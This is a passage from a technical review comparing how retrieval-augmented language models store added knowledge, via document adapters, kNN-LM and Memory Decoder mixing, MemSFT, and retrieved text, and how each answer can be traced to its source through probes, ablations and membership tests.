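The adapters add 9.34 points without the story but only 4.97 with it, so the interaction is −4.37. On QuALITY, a multiple-choice test about long texts, the adapters raised the score from 32.01 to 42.42 without the text but lowered it from 70.20 to 69.22 with it. An adapter that is useful on its own may therefore add nothing once the model has the text.

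### What an adapter hides

An auditor can't read the sentence about Oslo in an adapter's weights. They can check that the original document supports the answer, but the model used an adapter trained on a rewritten version instead of the document itself. If the rewriting changed "Oslo" to "Bergen", the adapter would contain an error that isn't in the document. Keeping the training texts alongside each adapter would let an auditor find such errors.

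Adapters also make it harder to trace an answer to a particular sentence. ContextCite can delete one sentence from the input and measure the effect, but an adapter has no separate part for each sentence, so an engineer would have to train another adapter without the sentence to test it. Su and colleagues estimate that preparing an adapter takes about as much computation as generating text twelve times as long as the document. Correcting a sentence takes the same amount, but removing a whole document only requires deleting its adapter file. Replacing the base model requires retraining every adapter.

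Later systems try to reduce this burden, sometimes by giving up the separate files. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes one that stores a whole collection in a few shared adapters and chooses among them for each question. An engineer using such a system has no separate file for the Norvik document to leave out. Other systems train a second network to convert a document into an adapter. This keeps one adapter per document, but *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters* (2025) found it less effective than training each adapter individually.

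### Task behaviour stored with the facts

Every adapter in Parametric RAG learns from questions and answers, so it may store how to answer questions as well as what its document contains. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Task Subspaces for Composable Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, argue that this shared behaviour accumulates when the system merges several adapters. Write t for the part that all the adapters share and k₁, k₂ and so on for what each adds from its own document. The sum of ten adapters is then

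10t + k₁ + k₂ + … + k₁₀

The model needs t only once. The other nine copies push its weights further in the same direction and may drown out the facts.

This also complicates the leave-one-out test. Removing an adapter also removes a copy of t, which may change the answer even if the model used no fact from that document. A fairer test would replace the adapter with one trained on an unrelated document, which would have much the same t.

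Direct evidence suggests that document adapters have a shared part. Su and colleagues compared the weights of ordinary document adapters and found them highly similar whether or not the documents were related. A large shared t would produce this similarity, but the similarity doesn't show what the shared part does. The practice experiment is further evidence for a shared part, because 600 questions about other facts improved the scores so much.

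Their remedy, Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition, trains the two parts separately. They first train one task adapter on questions and answers drawn from about 1,500 documents, without showing the model the documents. They then freeze it and train a knowledge adapter for each document on top of it. Since the task adapter already supplies the answering behaviour, the knowledge adapter is less likely to learn it again.

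A further constraint keeps the two adapters from responding to the same features of the input. In a LoRA adapter, the rows of A determine which directions in the input it responds to. If A_T belongs to the task adapter and A_K to a knowledge adapter, their overlap is

‖A_T A_Kᵀ‖²

The overlap is the sum of the squared dot products between every row of A_T and every row of A_K. The "soft" version adds a penalty for this overlap during training. The "hard" version restricts A_K to directions in which the overlap is zero, which leaves the adapter fewer directions in which to learn.

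Suppose A_T is the row (1, 0) and A_K is the row (0, 1), so their overlap is zero. Given the input (3, 2), the task adapter responds to the 3 and the knowledge adapter to the 2, so both still affect the output. Zero overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that one adapter holds only behaviour and the other only facts. It also doesn't stop two knowledge adapters from interfering with each other, because the constraint applies only between each knowledge adapter and the task adapter.

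To answer a question, the system adds the task adapter once and a weighted average of the retrieved knowledge adapters. Su and colleagues tested this with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 retrieved documents on Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. Scores for ordinary document adapters often fell as the number of documents grew, while scores for both new versions generally changed less. The pattern varied between datasets and models, and ordinary retrieval remained competitive in some cases. The researchers call the work a preliminary report.

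The flatter curves may simply come from averaging the adapters, rather than from the separate task adapter. The original Parametric RAG adds its adapters together, whereas the new method averages them, and the sum of ten adapters is ten times as large as their average. Back and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they summed only three adapters, and that scaling the sum down closed most of the gap with averaging. Averaging the ordinary adapters too would show how much the separate task adapter contributes.

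Averaging also affects the leave-one-out test. If the system drops one of three equally weighted adapters, it may raise the weights of the other two from one third to one half. The answer could then change because the remaining adapters became stronger. Keeping their weights at one third avoids this.

### Capacity and choosing the right adapter

An adapter can store only a limited amount of information. Back and colleagues measured this limit at ranks from 2 to 1,024, using invented names and phone numbers and false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". At each rank, accuracy held steady until the amount of text passed a certain point, then fell sharply. Higher-rank adapters could store more in total, but low-rank adapters, around rank 4, stored the most per weight.

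This favours many small adapters over one large one. With 64,000 tokens (word fragments) of phone numbers, eight adapters of rank 4 remained accurate, while a single adapter of rank 32 with the same total number of weights was overloaded. However, the experimenters made sure the system always used the right small adapter.

Real systems have to choose which adapter to use, which is called routing. For a more realistic test, Back and colleagues trained a separate adapter on the introduction of each of 15 recent research papers and asked 450 questions about them. The system picked the adapter whose text seemed closest in meaning to the question. It scored far below a system that always had the right adapter, and sometimes below a single adapter trained on all 15 introductions. Storing documents separately can therefore make answers easier to trace but also worse.

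Merging the three most likely adapters repaired some of this damage. The best method, TIES, removes small or conflicting changes before combining the adapters, and it raised the score to about that of the single adapter. Loading three adapters makes it more likely that the right one is present, but it also weakens that adapter's effect. When the experimenters merged only adapters they knew to be relevant, the score was highest with one and fell with each addition up to five.

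*LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025) addresses routing in libraries of thousands of adapters. LAG is one of several routers that choose adapters for each token rather than once per question. Back and colleagues tested LAG and two others, and none consistently closed the gap to perfect routing. Choosing by token allows a more detailed log, since an engineer could see which adapters were active when the model wrote "Oslo". But the result of rerunning the answer without one of those adapters is harder to interpret, because the router may choose a different adapter in its place.

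### Tracing a wrong answer

Suppose the system answers "Bergen" when someone asks where Norvik is based. The engineer should first check whether the log lists the Norvik adapter. If it doesn't, she can load the adapter by hand and ask again. If the answer changes to "Oslo", the fault was in retrieval, and the adapter needs no repair.

If the log does list the Norvik adapter, the engineer can run it without the other two. If the model still answers "Bergen", the adapter probably never learned the fact, or learned a false version of it. She can also give the base model the original document as text. An answer of "Oslo" would mean that the document is correct and the model can extract the answer from it. She can then check the training texts, since the rewriting may have dropped or changed the location, or the three questions may not have covered it. If the texts are correct, she can train the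 adapter for longer or give it a higher rank.

If the model answers "Oslo" with only the Norvik adapter loaded but "Bergen" with all three merged, the cause is interference. Removing the other adapters one at a time may identify the one responsible. Scaling down all three is also worth trying, since the problem may be the size of their sum rather than any one document.

A model can fail to answer a question that needs two documents even when each adapter works, as in the earlier example of Anna's employer. *Position* proves that summed adapters fail to combine facts from two documents, and the proof also covers weighted averages and Arrow, a router that weights adapters by how closely the model's internal state matches the directions they respond to. Removing or rescaling adapters wouldn't fix this, but putting both documents in the input might. In the story experiments of Back and colleagues,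 adding text helped most when the knowledge was spread over several adapters.

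## A separate memory whose predictions are mixed with the model's

An adapter changes the calculations inside the model, and because the functions between layers are nonlinear, no one can say what share of an answer came from the adapter. Some systems avoid this problem by keeping the added knowledge in a separate memory. The base model and the memory each predict the next token, and the system combines only their output probabilities.

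### A store of contexts and next tokens

These systems follow the pattern of kNN-LM, which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). To build its store, an engineer runs the base model over a collection of texts and saves the model's internal state (a list of numbers) at every position, along with the token that came next. One entry from the sentence "Norvik is based in Oslo" pairs the state after "Norvik is based in" with "Oslo" (counted here as one token).

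When the model answers a question, the system compares its current state with the stored ones and finds the k nearest. Each neighbour votes for the token that followed it. A neighbour at distance d has a vote of size exp(−d/τ), so closer neighbours count for more, and the setting τ controls how much more. Dividing by the total turns the votes into probabilities. If there are five equally distant neighbours, four followed by "Oslo" and one by "Bergen", the memory gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The system then mixes them with the model's own probabilities:

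p = λ p_memory + (1 − λ) p_model

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Khandelwal and colleagues measured the benefit by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the actual next token a higher probability. A model that always divided its probability evenly among 16 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 16. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the store lowered a strong model's perplexity by 2.9 points, to 15.79. The store contained only text that the model had already been trained on, so even a second copy of the same facts was useful. The gains were clearest for rare patterns such as facts.

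### An exact share for each source

Suppose λ is 0.25 and the model alone gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.1. The mixture is then

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2 + 0.075 = 0.275

The memory's share is 0.2/0.275, or about 73%. This split is exact because the last step is an addition, with no nonlinear function, such as a ReLU, after it.

The share can also be read as a probability. If the system picked a source at random for each token, the memory a quarter of the time and the model otherwise, and then drew the token from that source, it would still write "Oslo" with probability 0.275. When it wrote "Oslo", the token would have come from the memory 73% of the time. A system that worked this way could log its choices, giving every token one recorded source.

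In kNN-LM, the split can be broken down to individual entries. Each of the four "Oslo" entries supplies 0.05, or 18% of the total. If the engineer has recorded where each entry came from, an auditor can read the original sentence.

But a share describes how the system calculated a probability, not what would have happened without the source:

| | Amount supplied to "Oslo" | Fall in probability if removed |
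|---|---|---|
| Whole memory | 0.2 | 0.175 |
| One "Oslo" entry | 0.05 | 0.0125 |

Removing the memory raises the model's weight from 0.75 to 1, so the probability of "Oslo" falls only to 0.1. Removing one entry leaves the other three with three of the four remaining votes, assuming that no new neighbour takes the empty place. Redundancy widens the gap between a source's share of the probability and the effect of removing that source. If the memory and the model both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the memory's share is 25%, but the probability stays at 0.9 without it.

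### How earlier tokens steer later ones

Suppose the system writes "Norvik is based in Oslo, the capital of Norway." The memory has most of the share at "Oslo", and the model probably has most of it at "Norway", since an ordinary model can complete that phrase easily. But without the memory, the model might have written "Bergen, on the west coast" and never reached "Norway". Each source's predictions depend on all the preceding tokens, including those the other source made likely, and the shares don't measure this influence.

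For the same reason, a whole sentence has no single share. Write m₁ and m₂ for the amounts that the memory supplies to two successive tokens, and b₁ and b₂ for the base model's amounts. The probability of the pair is

(m₁ + b₁)(m₂ + b₂) = m₁m₂ + m₁b₂ + b₁m₂ + b₁b₂

The two middle terms belong to both sources. A 20-token answer has about a million terms, and all but two belong to both sources. Measuring the memory's effect on a whole answer therefore requires ablating it, by setting λ to zero and generating the answer again from the start.

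### Replacing the store with a trained module

A store of this kind is very large. For GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, the store built from about 100 million tokens of Wikipedia takes up nearly 500 gigabytes. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the store with a small language model trained to output the probabilities that a lookup would have produced. The training objective gives equal weight to matching the lookup and predicting the actual next token. After training, the store is no longer needed. The module reads the same text as the base model, and the system mixes their outputs with a fixed λ, so it is still possible to calculate exactly how much of a token's probability came from the module.

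A Memory Decoder the size of GPT-2 small reduced GPT-2 small's perplexity from 24.89 to 13.36, while kNN-LM's datastore reduced it to 15.62. In a separate speed test, a Memory Decoder took 1.28 times as long as the base model alone, and kNN-LM took 2.17 times as long.

The module no longer has entries that an auditor can read, and the discarded store cannot replace them, as these probabilities from Cao and colleagues show. The last column applies the formula with λ = 0.6, a typical setting in their experiments.

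| Next token | Module | Store | Base model | Module's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jacobi", after "Derek" | 68.94% | 9.39% | 0.12% | 99.9% |
| "1906", the year of a ship's launch | 98.65% | 40.62% | 1.57% | 99% |
| "on", in "role on the television series" | 40.11% | 8.07% | 45.51% | 57% |

The name "Jacobi" clearly came from the module, but the module assigned it seven times the probability that the store did, so entries in the store can't fully explain the prediction. The module also learned directly from the text, and it started as a copy of GPT-2 small, which had already been trained. The share therefore identifies the right set of weights, but not which text produced the answer. Removing a fact also requires retraining or unlearning, whereas kNN-LM only requires deleting entries.

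The row for "on" shows that the module's share can be misleading for ordinary words. The base model gave "on" a higher probability than the module did, but the module's share is still more than half because λ is above one half.

*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compresses the store differently. Its module takes the base model's internal state from about 70% of the way through the layers, rather than the text, and turns it directly into probabilities. This shrinks a 40-terabyte store covering 5 billion tokens to a 4-gigabyte module. However, it separates the memory from the base model less fully, because a fault in the base model's state can cause a wrong prediction that is logged as the memory's. kNN-LM has the same weakness, since its lookup also starts from the base model's state. A Memory Decoder reads the text directly, so its probabilities for a given text stay the same whichever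 base model it accompanies. One Memory Decoder with 0.5 billion weights improved Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights.

The word "memory" fits the largest of these modules less well. In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) paired a base model of 410 million weights with a module of 6.9 billion. The pair averaged 37.34 on 17 benchmarks, against 29.86 for the base model alone and 37.24 for a single model of 12 billion weights. The module started from a fully trained language model, so it can also draw on general abilities of its own. A high share for such a module therefore doesn't show that a fact from the stored collection was responsible.

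### MemSFT

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example questions and answers, and often damages abilities that the examples don't exercise. To prevent this forgetting, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemSFT*, froze the base model's weights and trained a separate memory for each of three fields (biology, geoscience and law). Each memory was a copy of Qwen3-8B, trained much as Cao and colleagues had trained theirs, with a store built from the answers in that field's training examples. They used each memory with base models of 8, 14, 32 and 235 billion weights, except the law memory, which they tested only with the 14-billion-weight model.

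A small network called the router chooses a new λ for every token. Its inputs are the internal states of both models and measures of how confident each one is. It learns from a mixture of specialist and general examples, with a penalty that pushes λ up on the specialist ones and down on the others. For the token at position t, the combination is

p = λₜ p_memory + (1 − λₜ) p_model

This is the kNN-LM formula with a λ that varies by token, so the memory's share of the chosen token's probability can again be calculated exactly. The system has to log λₜ and the probabilities that the memory and the model each gave the token, because the share depends on all three. If λₜ is 0.5, the memory's probability is 0.8 and the model's is 0.1, the memory's share is 89%.

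The router can also introduce errors. If the system gives a wrong biological label, an engineer can force λₜ to 1 at that token and then to 0. If either setting produces the right label, one source had the answer and the router gave it too little weight.

In one example, the system had to decide whether a stretch of DNA was a core promoter, a region where the copying of a gene begins. The memory's weight, λ, averaged 0.18 over the words of the explanation and 0.93 for the verdict, "positive", so the explanation came mostly from the base model and the verdict almost entirely from the memory. An auditor shouldn't take such an explanation as the reason for the verdict, even though the memory had the explanation in its input when it predicted the verdict.

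These are the results for the base model with 14 billion weights. General ability is the average score on five tests, which include mathematics, following instructions and general knowledge.

| | Biology | General ability after biology | Law | General ability after law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.64 | 83.22 | 49.83 | 83.22 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.16 | 51.83 | 55.03 | 72.96 |
| LoRA | 32.07 | 73.61 | 56.45 | 69.71 |
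| MemSFT | 42.92 | 83.62 | 56.47 | 83.79 |

Full fine-tuning on biology cut the mathematics score from 96.4 to 31.2. The router had the advantage of training on about 15,000 general examples, but this explains only part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues trained LoRA on equal numbers of biology and general examples, it scored 34.52 on biology and 78.52 on general ability. With the 235-billion model, MemSFT raised the biology score from 1.14 to 42.05 and left general ability at 87.1. They did not fine-tune this model, their largest, so the results don't show how much it would have forgotten.

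The biology scores for the four base models, from smallest to largest, were 42.84, 42.92, 42.82 and 42.05. Making the base model almost thirty times as large did not improve the score, which suggests that the memory answers these questions nearly alone. Wang and colleagues also replaced the memory with an ordinary fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and trained a router for it. This combination scored 37.34 on biology, exactly what the fine-tuned model scores by itself, which again suggests that the added module answers nearly alone. It scored 83.81 on general ability, so the frozen base and the router protect general ability even without the memory. On these tests, MemSFT works much like a switch between two models. This makes its answers easy to attribute, but the tests give little evidence that it can combine knowledge from both.

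About half of the average gain in law comes from one of the 19 tasks, picking out names and similar items in a text, where the score rose from 7.03 to 71.09. A jump that large may come more from learning the expected answer format than from learning law. On questions of legal knowledge, LoRA scored 79.0 and MemSFT 72.6. Like the document adapters, this memory probably holds task behaviour as well as facts.

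### Where mixing helps little

A mixed probability always lies between the two that went into it, so a memory with a small λ can't outweigh a confident model. Suppose the model gives "Bergen" 0.85 and "Oslo" 0.1, while the memory still favours "Oslo" by 0.8 to 0.2. With λ at 0.25, "Bergen" gets 0.69 and wins. "Oslo" wins only if λ is above 0.56, and a fixed λ that high worsens results elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues fixed it at 0.7 for the 14-billion model, the biology score reached only 29.65 and mathematics fell to 22.04. The router is meant to solve this problem, and it did so in their tests.

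Critics, including Geng, Zhao and Rush in their 2024 paper *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, also doubt that output mixing helps with reasoning. A lookup finds what followed similar text, but the question "Where is Anna's employer based?" resembles neither "Anna works for Norvik" nor "Norvik is based in Oslo". The lookup could succeed if the model first wrote "Anna works for Norvik, which is based in".

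Wei and colleagues tested kNN-LM with a Llama 2 model and a Mistral model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. Llama 2's score went from 22.72 to 22.66 and Mistral's from 20.96 to 21.20. But the memory's weight, λ, was only 0.1, and Llama 2 didn't improve on Natural Questions either (23.18 to 23.16), where most questions need only one fact. The small weight may therefore explain the weak HotpotQA results as much as difficulty with reasoning does. Their trained MLP module raised both models' scores by about 3 points on HotpotQA and about 4 on Natural Questions, so better recall could account for the HotpotQA gain. Placing documents in the input raised Mistral's HotpotQA score by 8.8 points but lowered Llama 2's by 3.1.

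There is less evidence about long answers. Perplexity, the main measure for kNN-LM and Memory Decoder, scores each token after the correct preceding text, so a bad prediction doesn't affect later ones. Wang and colleagues also tested the system on text it generated itself. With λ fixed at 0.3, mathematics scores fell from 96.4 to 83.6 and instruction-following scores from 85.7 to 58.4, as one would expect if small disturbances accumulate. But scores hardly changed on a Chinese knowledge test that also let the model reason before answering, so length can't be the whole explanation. The router removed these losses, but on general tasks it does so largely by excluding the memory. It is still unclear how well mixing works for long specialist answers. Wang and colleagues left out the harder version of their geoscience task because it requires much longer lists of numbers, which the system doesn't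 reliably produce in the right form. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing such lists as text rather than to the mixing.

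## Retrieved documents read by an ordinary language model

In kNN-LM and MemSFT, the memory and the base model each produce probabilities for the next token, and the system adds them in the last step. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation instead pastes the retrieved document into the model's input. The model then computes one set of probabilities from the document, the question and its own weights in a single forward pass, with no separate step for each source. The document still has its own file, so an engineer can correct it, delete it or log its use without changing the model.

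### Where the document and the weights meet

Most language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token and update it in one layer after another. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's state separately. If a document in the input contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", attention can carry "Paris" from the document to the position where the answer begins. The feed-forward parts can also supply "Paris" from stored facts, without the document. Both parts add their results to the same hidden state.

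Suppose the document raises one number in that state by 2 and a stored fact raises it by 3. The next layer receives only the total rise of 5, which could also have come from contributions of 4 and 1. A researcher who recorded every intermediate result could still see the 2 and the 3. But the next layer applies nonlinear functions to the sum, so the two contributions don't remain separate in the answer, and the same is true of contributions from an adapter and its base model.

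Attention and feed-forward parts also don't correspond neatly to document and memory. Attention uses trained weights to find the relevant sentence, and the feed-forward parts process whatever attention has copied from the document. A document can't produce an answer without the weights, so there is no equivalent of setting λ to 1 in MemSFT, where the answer comes from the external source alone. An engineer can only remove the document and see how the model answers. If the answer is "Paris" with and without the document, the document was not necessary, but the model may still have used it.

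Yu and colleagues call this situation the attribution blind spot, and they explain why the usual checks miss it. A faithfulness check looks for contradictions between the answer and the document, and here there are none. A citation check tests whether the cited document supports the answer, but a model can cite the right page after answering from memory, or use a page without citing it. A membership test determines whether a document was in the model's training data, and the result is the same however the model uses the document when answering.

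### Comparing hidden states with and without the document

Since the answer looks the same either way, Yu and colleagues looked for a difference in the hidden states. Their method, Computational Reality Monitoring (CRM), takes its name from psychologists' research on how people distinguish things they perceived from things they imagined. The model processes a prompt twice, once with the document and once without it. At each chosen layer, the method takes the last token's hidden state from both runs and subtracts one from the other. It then reduces this difference, a list of several thousand numbers, to a single number by projecting it onto a fixed direction v:

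score = (h_with − h_without) · v

If the difference is (3, 1) and v is (0.8, 0.6), the score is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. The direction v is the first principal component of the differences in a sample of 100 passages, which is the direction along which they vary most. Each passage gets one score per layer, or 10 to 23 scores in the main experiment. A simple classifier then learns to predict from these scores whether the passage was in the model's pre-training data (a member) or not (a non-member).

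The main experiment used 250 Wikipedia passages from a test set called WikiMIA, half of them members. The results below are AUC scores, which give the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The likelihood tests use only the probability the model assigns to the passage, which tends to be higher for text the model was trained on. The next column shows results for a classifier that reads the model's final hidden state for the passage, without comparing two runs.

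| | Best likelihood test | Single hidden state | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.565 | 0.832 | 0.778 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.575 | 0.812 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.575 | 0.732 | 0.869 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.596 | 0.718 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.583 | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.579 | 0.739 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.562 | 0.773 | 0.840 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.567 | 0.775 | 0.951 |
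| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.550 | 0.743 | 0.923 |

CRM scores 0.71 to 0.95, well above the 0.55 to 0.60 of the likelihood tests. Its lead over the single hidden state is smaller, and it scores lower than the single state on both Llama models. Much of the improvement over the likelihood tests therefore comes from using the model's internal states rather than from comparing the two runs. However, CRM uses far fewer numbers than the single state, which has more than 3,500.

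The exact scores call for some caution. The paper reports both 0.778 and 0.957 for Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, without clearly explaining the difference. A variant that uses the membership labels to choose v scored 0.97 to 0.98 on three models, but its 250 test passages included the 100 whose labels were used to choose v.

Yu and colleagues also added random noise to blocks of layers to find which carry the signal. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, noise in layers 4 to 8 lowered the AUC by about 0.4. In Llama-3.1-8B, noise in the last seven layers lowered it by only 0.021, roughly as much as it normally varies between test splits. Noise in the first eight or nine layers lowered it by 0.26 to 0.41 in all three models tested. The large drop in Qwen may therefore only mean that noise near the start of a network disrupts all the later layers.

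Yu and colleagues state explicitly that even a perfect CRM score wouldn't identify the source of an answer. A model could answer from memory when the passage is a member of its training data, but it may still read the answer from the passage. A non-member passage may contain facts that the model learned elsewhere. For example, a page written after the model's training may name the capital of France, a fact already stored in the model's weights. CRM also measures a difference between groups of passages, so it can't establish the source of any single answer. Yu and colleagues conclude that the next step is an experiment that forces the model to use one source or the other, so that the true source is known.

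### Old pages and new pages

It is also doubtful that CRM detects membership. WikiMIA's members are old Wikipedia pages and its non-members are newer ones, so a classifier can separate them by age. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) demonstrates this with classifiers that use only the text, not a model's output. One checks whether the latest date mentioned in a passage is before 2023. On WikiMIA and seven other datasets, such classifiers beat the best published membership tests. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also suggests that the age difference explains earlier high scores, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) warns that an updated version, WikiMIA-24, probably has the same flaw.

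A passage about an election in 2015 and one about an election in 2023 will produce different hidden states in any model that can distinguish the two dates. CRM could therefore score well without detecting memory.

The sources also disagree about WikiMIA's dates. Yu and colleagues say the member pages end in March 2017 and the non-member pages start in February 2018, whereas *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* gives the start of 2017 and the start of 2023. All nine models came out in 2024. If the 2018 date is right, their training data probably included many of the "unseen" pages too, and some overlap is possible even with the 2023 date. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels show likely exposure rather than confirmed inclusion in the training data.

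The controls don't rule out the passages' age as an explanation for CRM's result. One control replaced the random non-members with the ones most similar in meaning to each member, and the AUC changed by at most 0.058 on three models. This makes topic an unlikely explanation, but two passages on the same topic can be years apart. Another control shuffled the labels, and the AUC fell to about 0.5. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to both age and memory, so the AUC would fall whichever one produced the original score. A more direct check would be a classifier given only the words of the same 250 passages. If it also scored 0.9, memory would not be needed to explain CRM's result.

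CRM did about as well on BookMIA, a set of book excerpts, scoring 0.84 to 0.97 on three models. But on MIMIR, another membership benchmark, it scored between 0.485 and 0.552, no better than guessing. Yu and colleagues explain that MIMIR takes its members from the Pile, a large public collection of training text, and its non-members from Wikipedia and patents, so the two groups also differ in type of text.

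This explanation is hard to accept, because a difference in the type of text should make the two groups easier to separate. Other descriptions of MIMIR also contradict it. According to *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, which introduced the benchmark, the non-members come from the Pile's own test samples. *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA* (2025) says that random shuffling before the split prevents any large difference between the groups. If these descriptions are right, MIMIR is the fairer test, and CRM fails when it can't use the age of the text.

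The failure isn't conclusive either. Most membership tests score close to chance on MIMIR, as *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) points out. MIMIR's labels also record whether a text was in the Pile's training set, whereas the developers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen have not published their training data. If that data included both MIMIR's members and its non-members, CRM would have no difference to find. Running CRM on a model such as Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, would settle whether the labels caused the failure.

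### Labelling examples by testing recall

The training data of these models may be secret, but anyone can test what a model can recall. Brink and colleagues used such a test to label their examples, deleting the names that the model could recall and leaving in the ones it couldn't. They used the resulting dataset, AttriWiki, to train probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's hidden states as input.

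The examples came from 20,000 Wikipedia pages. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, chose up to three names from each passage. If any of the three recall tests produced the name, or something close enough in meaning, the name counted as known. This rule discards some usable examples, but it reduces the risk that a name labelled as coming from the text was also in the weights. GPT-4o-mini then added an unfinished sentence, such as "The capital is called", for the model under study to complete. In examples where the name stayed in the text, GPT-4o-mini deleted a different name so that a missing name wouldn't reveal the label.

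This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes learned to classify each answer as coming from the text or from memory, and the test examples came from pages not used in training. The scores are macro-F1, which measures how well a classifier identifies both classes, with 1 being a perfect score. The F1 scores for Parametric RAG measured overlap in words instead.

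| What the classifier reads | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Words of the passage | 0.65–0.68 |
| Final layer, at the first token of the answer | 0.84 |
| Mixture of all layers, at the first token of the answer | 0.91–0.92 |
| Mixture of all layers, at the last token of the name | 0.94–0.96 |

The first row is the check that CRM lacks. The words give some information, but the hidden states give much more. The words are informative because passages about famous things contain more general terms, such as "countries" and "nationalities", while those about obscure things more often contain phrases such as "born in".

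The probes also worked on other datasets without further training. On SQuAD, where the answer is in a paragraph supplied with the question, the probe that mixes layers at the first token correctly labeled 92% to over 99% of the examples "text". On WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs, it correctly labeled 96% to over 99% "memory". A probe that detected only whether a paragraph was present would also get nearly everything right on these tests, so Brink and colleagues paired questions that a model could answer from memory with unrelated paragraphs. The probe still labeled 92% of the answers "memory", so it doesn't simply detect a paragraph.

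In another test, the documents contradicted what the model had learned, and the researchers inferred the source of each answer from which version the model gave. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 without any training on such conflicts, while an earlier probe trained on them scored 0.64 to 0.76. This supports the view that a probe can learn to identify sources without conflicting examples. Its scores were still well below those on AttriWiki and varied greatly between types of fact.

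The probe may partly detect whether the answer appears anywhere in the input. In AttriWiki, the name is present in every "text" example and absent from every "memory" example, so a probe could distinguish them by detecting only the name's presence. When Brink and colleagues used unrelated paragraphs that happened to contain the right answer, the probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's score fell to 0.541, close to guessing. The correct label for these examples is uncertain, because the model may have copied the name from the unrelated paragraph. Brink and colleagues also didn't check that every such paragraph was irrelevant.

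This uncertainty matters most when the model could have answered from either the document or its weights. The probe chose "text" in 87.1% of those cases, and Brink and colleagues conclude that models then overwhelmingly rely on the document. They argue correctly that the probe can't merely be detecting that the weights contain the fact, since it would then have chosen "memory". But a probe that detected the answer in the input would also choose "text". No independent record exists of which source the model used, so the 87.1% can't be checked.

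The probe may still be useful as a warning, because answers that it traced to the wrong source were wrong more often. The risk of an error rose by up to about 70% when the model needed its memory but the probe's output was "text", and by about 30% in the reverse case. A monitor could flag these answers for a second retrieval or a human check. It would need a new probe for each model, and it would miss many errors, because models also make mistakes when they use the right source.

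### Turning off feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, tried to weaken a model's use of memory and make it rely on the document, whereas a probe only observes the computation. They focused on cases in which the document is correct and the model's memory is wrong, as happens when someone updates a document but not the model.

They first asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct each question several times without a document and kept its most common answer if it came up at least half the time. Two other models then judged whether this answer contradicted the document. If both found a contradiction, the answer counted as "unfaithful".

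Each feed-forward layer contains thousands of units called neurons, and a neuron counts as active when its output is above zero. For every layer, Huang and colleagues calculated the gap between the proportion of neurons active during unfaithful answers and the proportion active during faithful ones, subtracting the second from the first. The gap was largest in layers 20 to 29 of the model's 32. They selected the eight layers with the largest gaps and multiplied the neurons' outputs there by a factor λ (unrelated to the mixing weight in kNN-LM). They set λ to 0, so these feed-forward layers contribute nothing, whereas λ = 1 would leave the model unchanged.

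They then fine-tuned the model to answer from documents. Part of this training penalises the model unless the document raises the probability of the correct answer by at least a set margin.

These are average scores over six sets of questions on which the model's memory contradicted the document. Higher is better in the first column and lower is better in the second.

| | Agreement with the document | Agreement with memory |
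|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 63.4 | 10.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Layers off only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Fine-tuning, selected layers off | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuning, random layers off | 67.7 | 7.2 |

The first row measures how well replacing a document updates an ordinary model's answers. On these questions, the model still gave its old answer about 11% of the time, even though the correct answer was in its input.

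Fine-tuning alone accounts for almost all of the improvement in the first column. Turning off the selected layers as well reduces agreement with memory by less than a point. Turning off random feed-forward layers instead is only slightly worse, so the eight selected layers don't behave like a distinct store of facts.

Another measurement suggests that these layers help the model use a document nearly as much as they help it use its memory. Huang and colleagues calculated the perplexity of the correct answer. Without a document, turning the layers off raised it from 28 to 262, about ninefold. With the document in the input, it rose from 7.4 to 46.9, about sixfold, and fell (to 1.6) only after fine-tuning. The sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with the table, where turning the layers off without fine-tuning gives better answers than ordinary retrieval.

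The way the layers were selected may also be a problem. The "unfaithful" label describes an answer the model gave before seeing the document, so the gap in activity may identify questions on which the model's memory is wrong rather than cases where it ignores a document.

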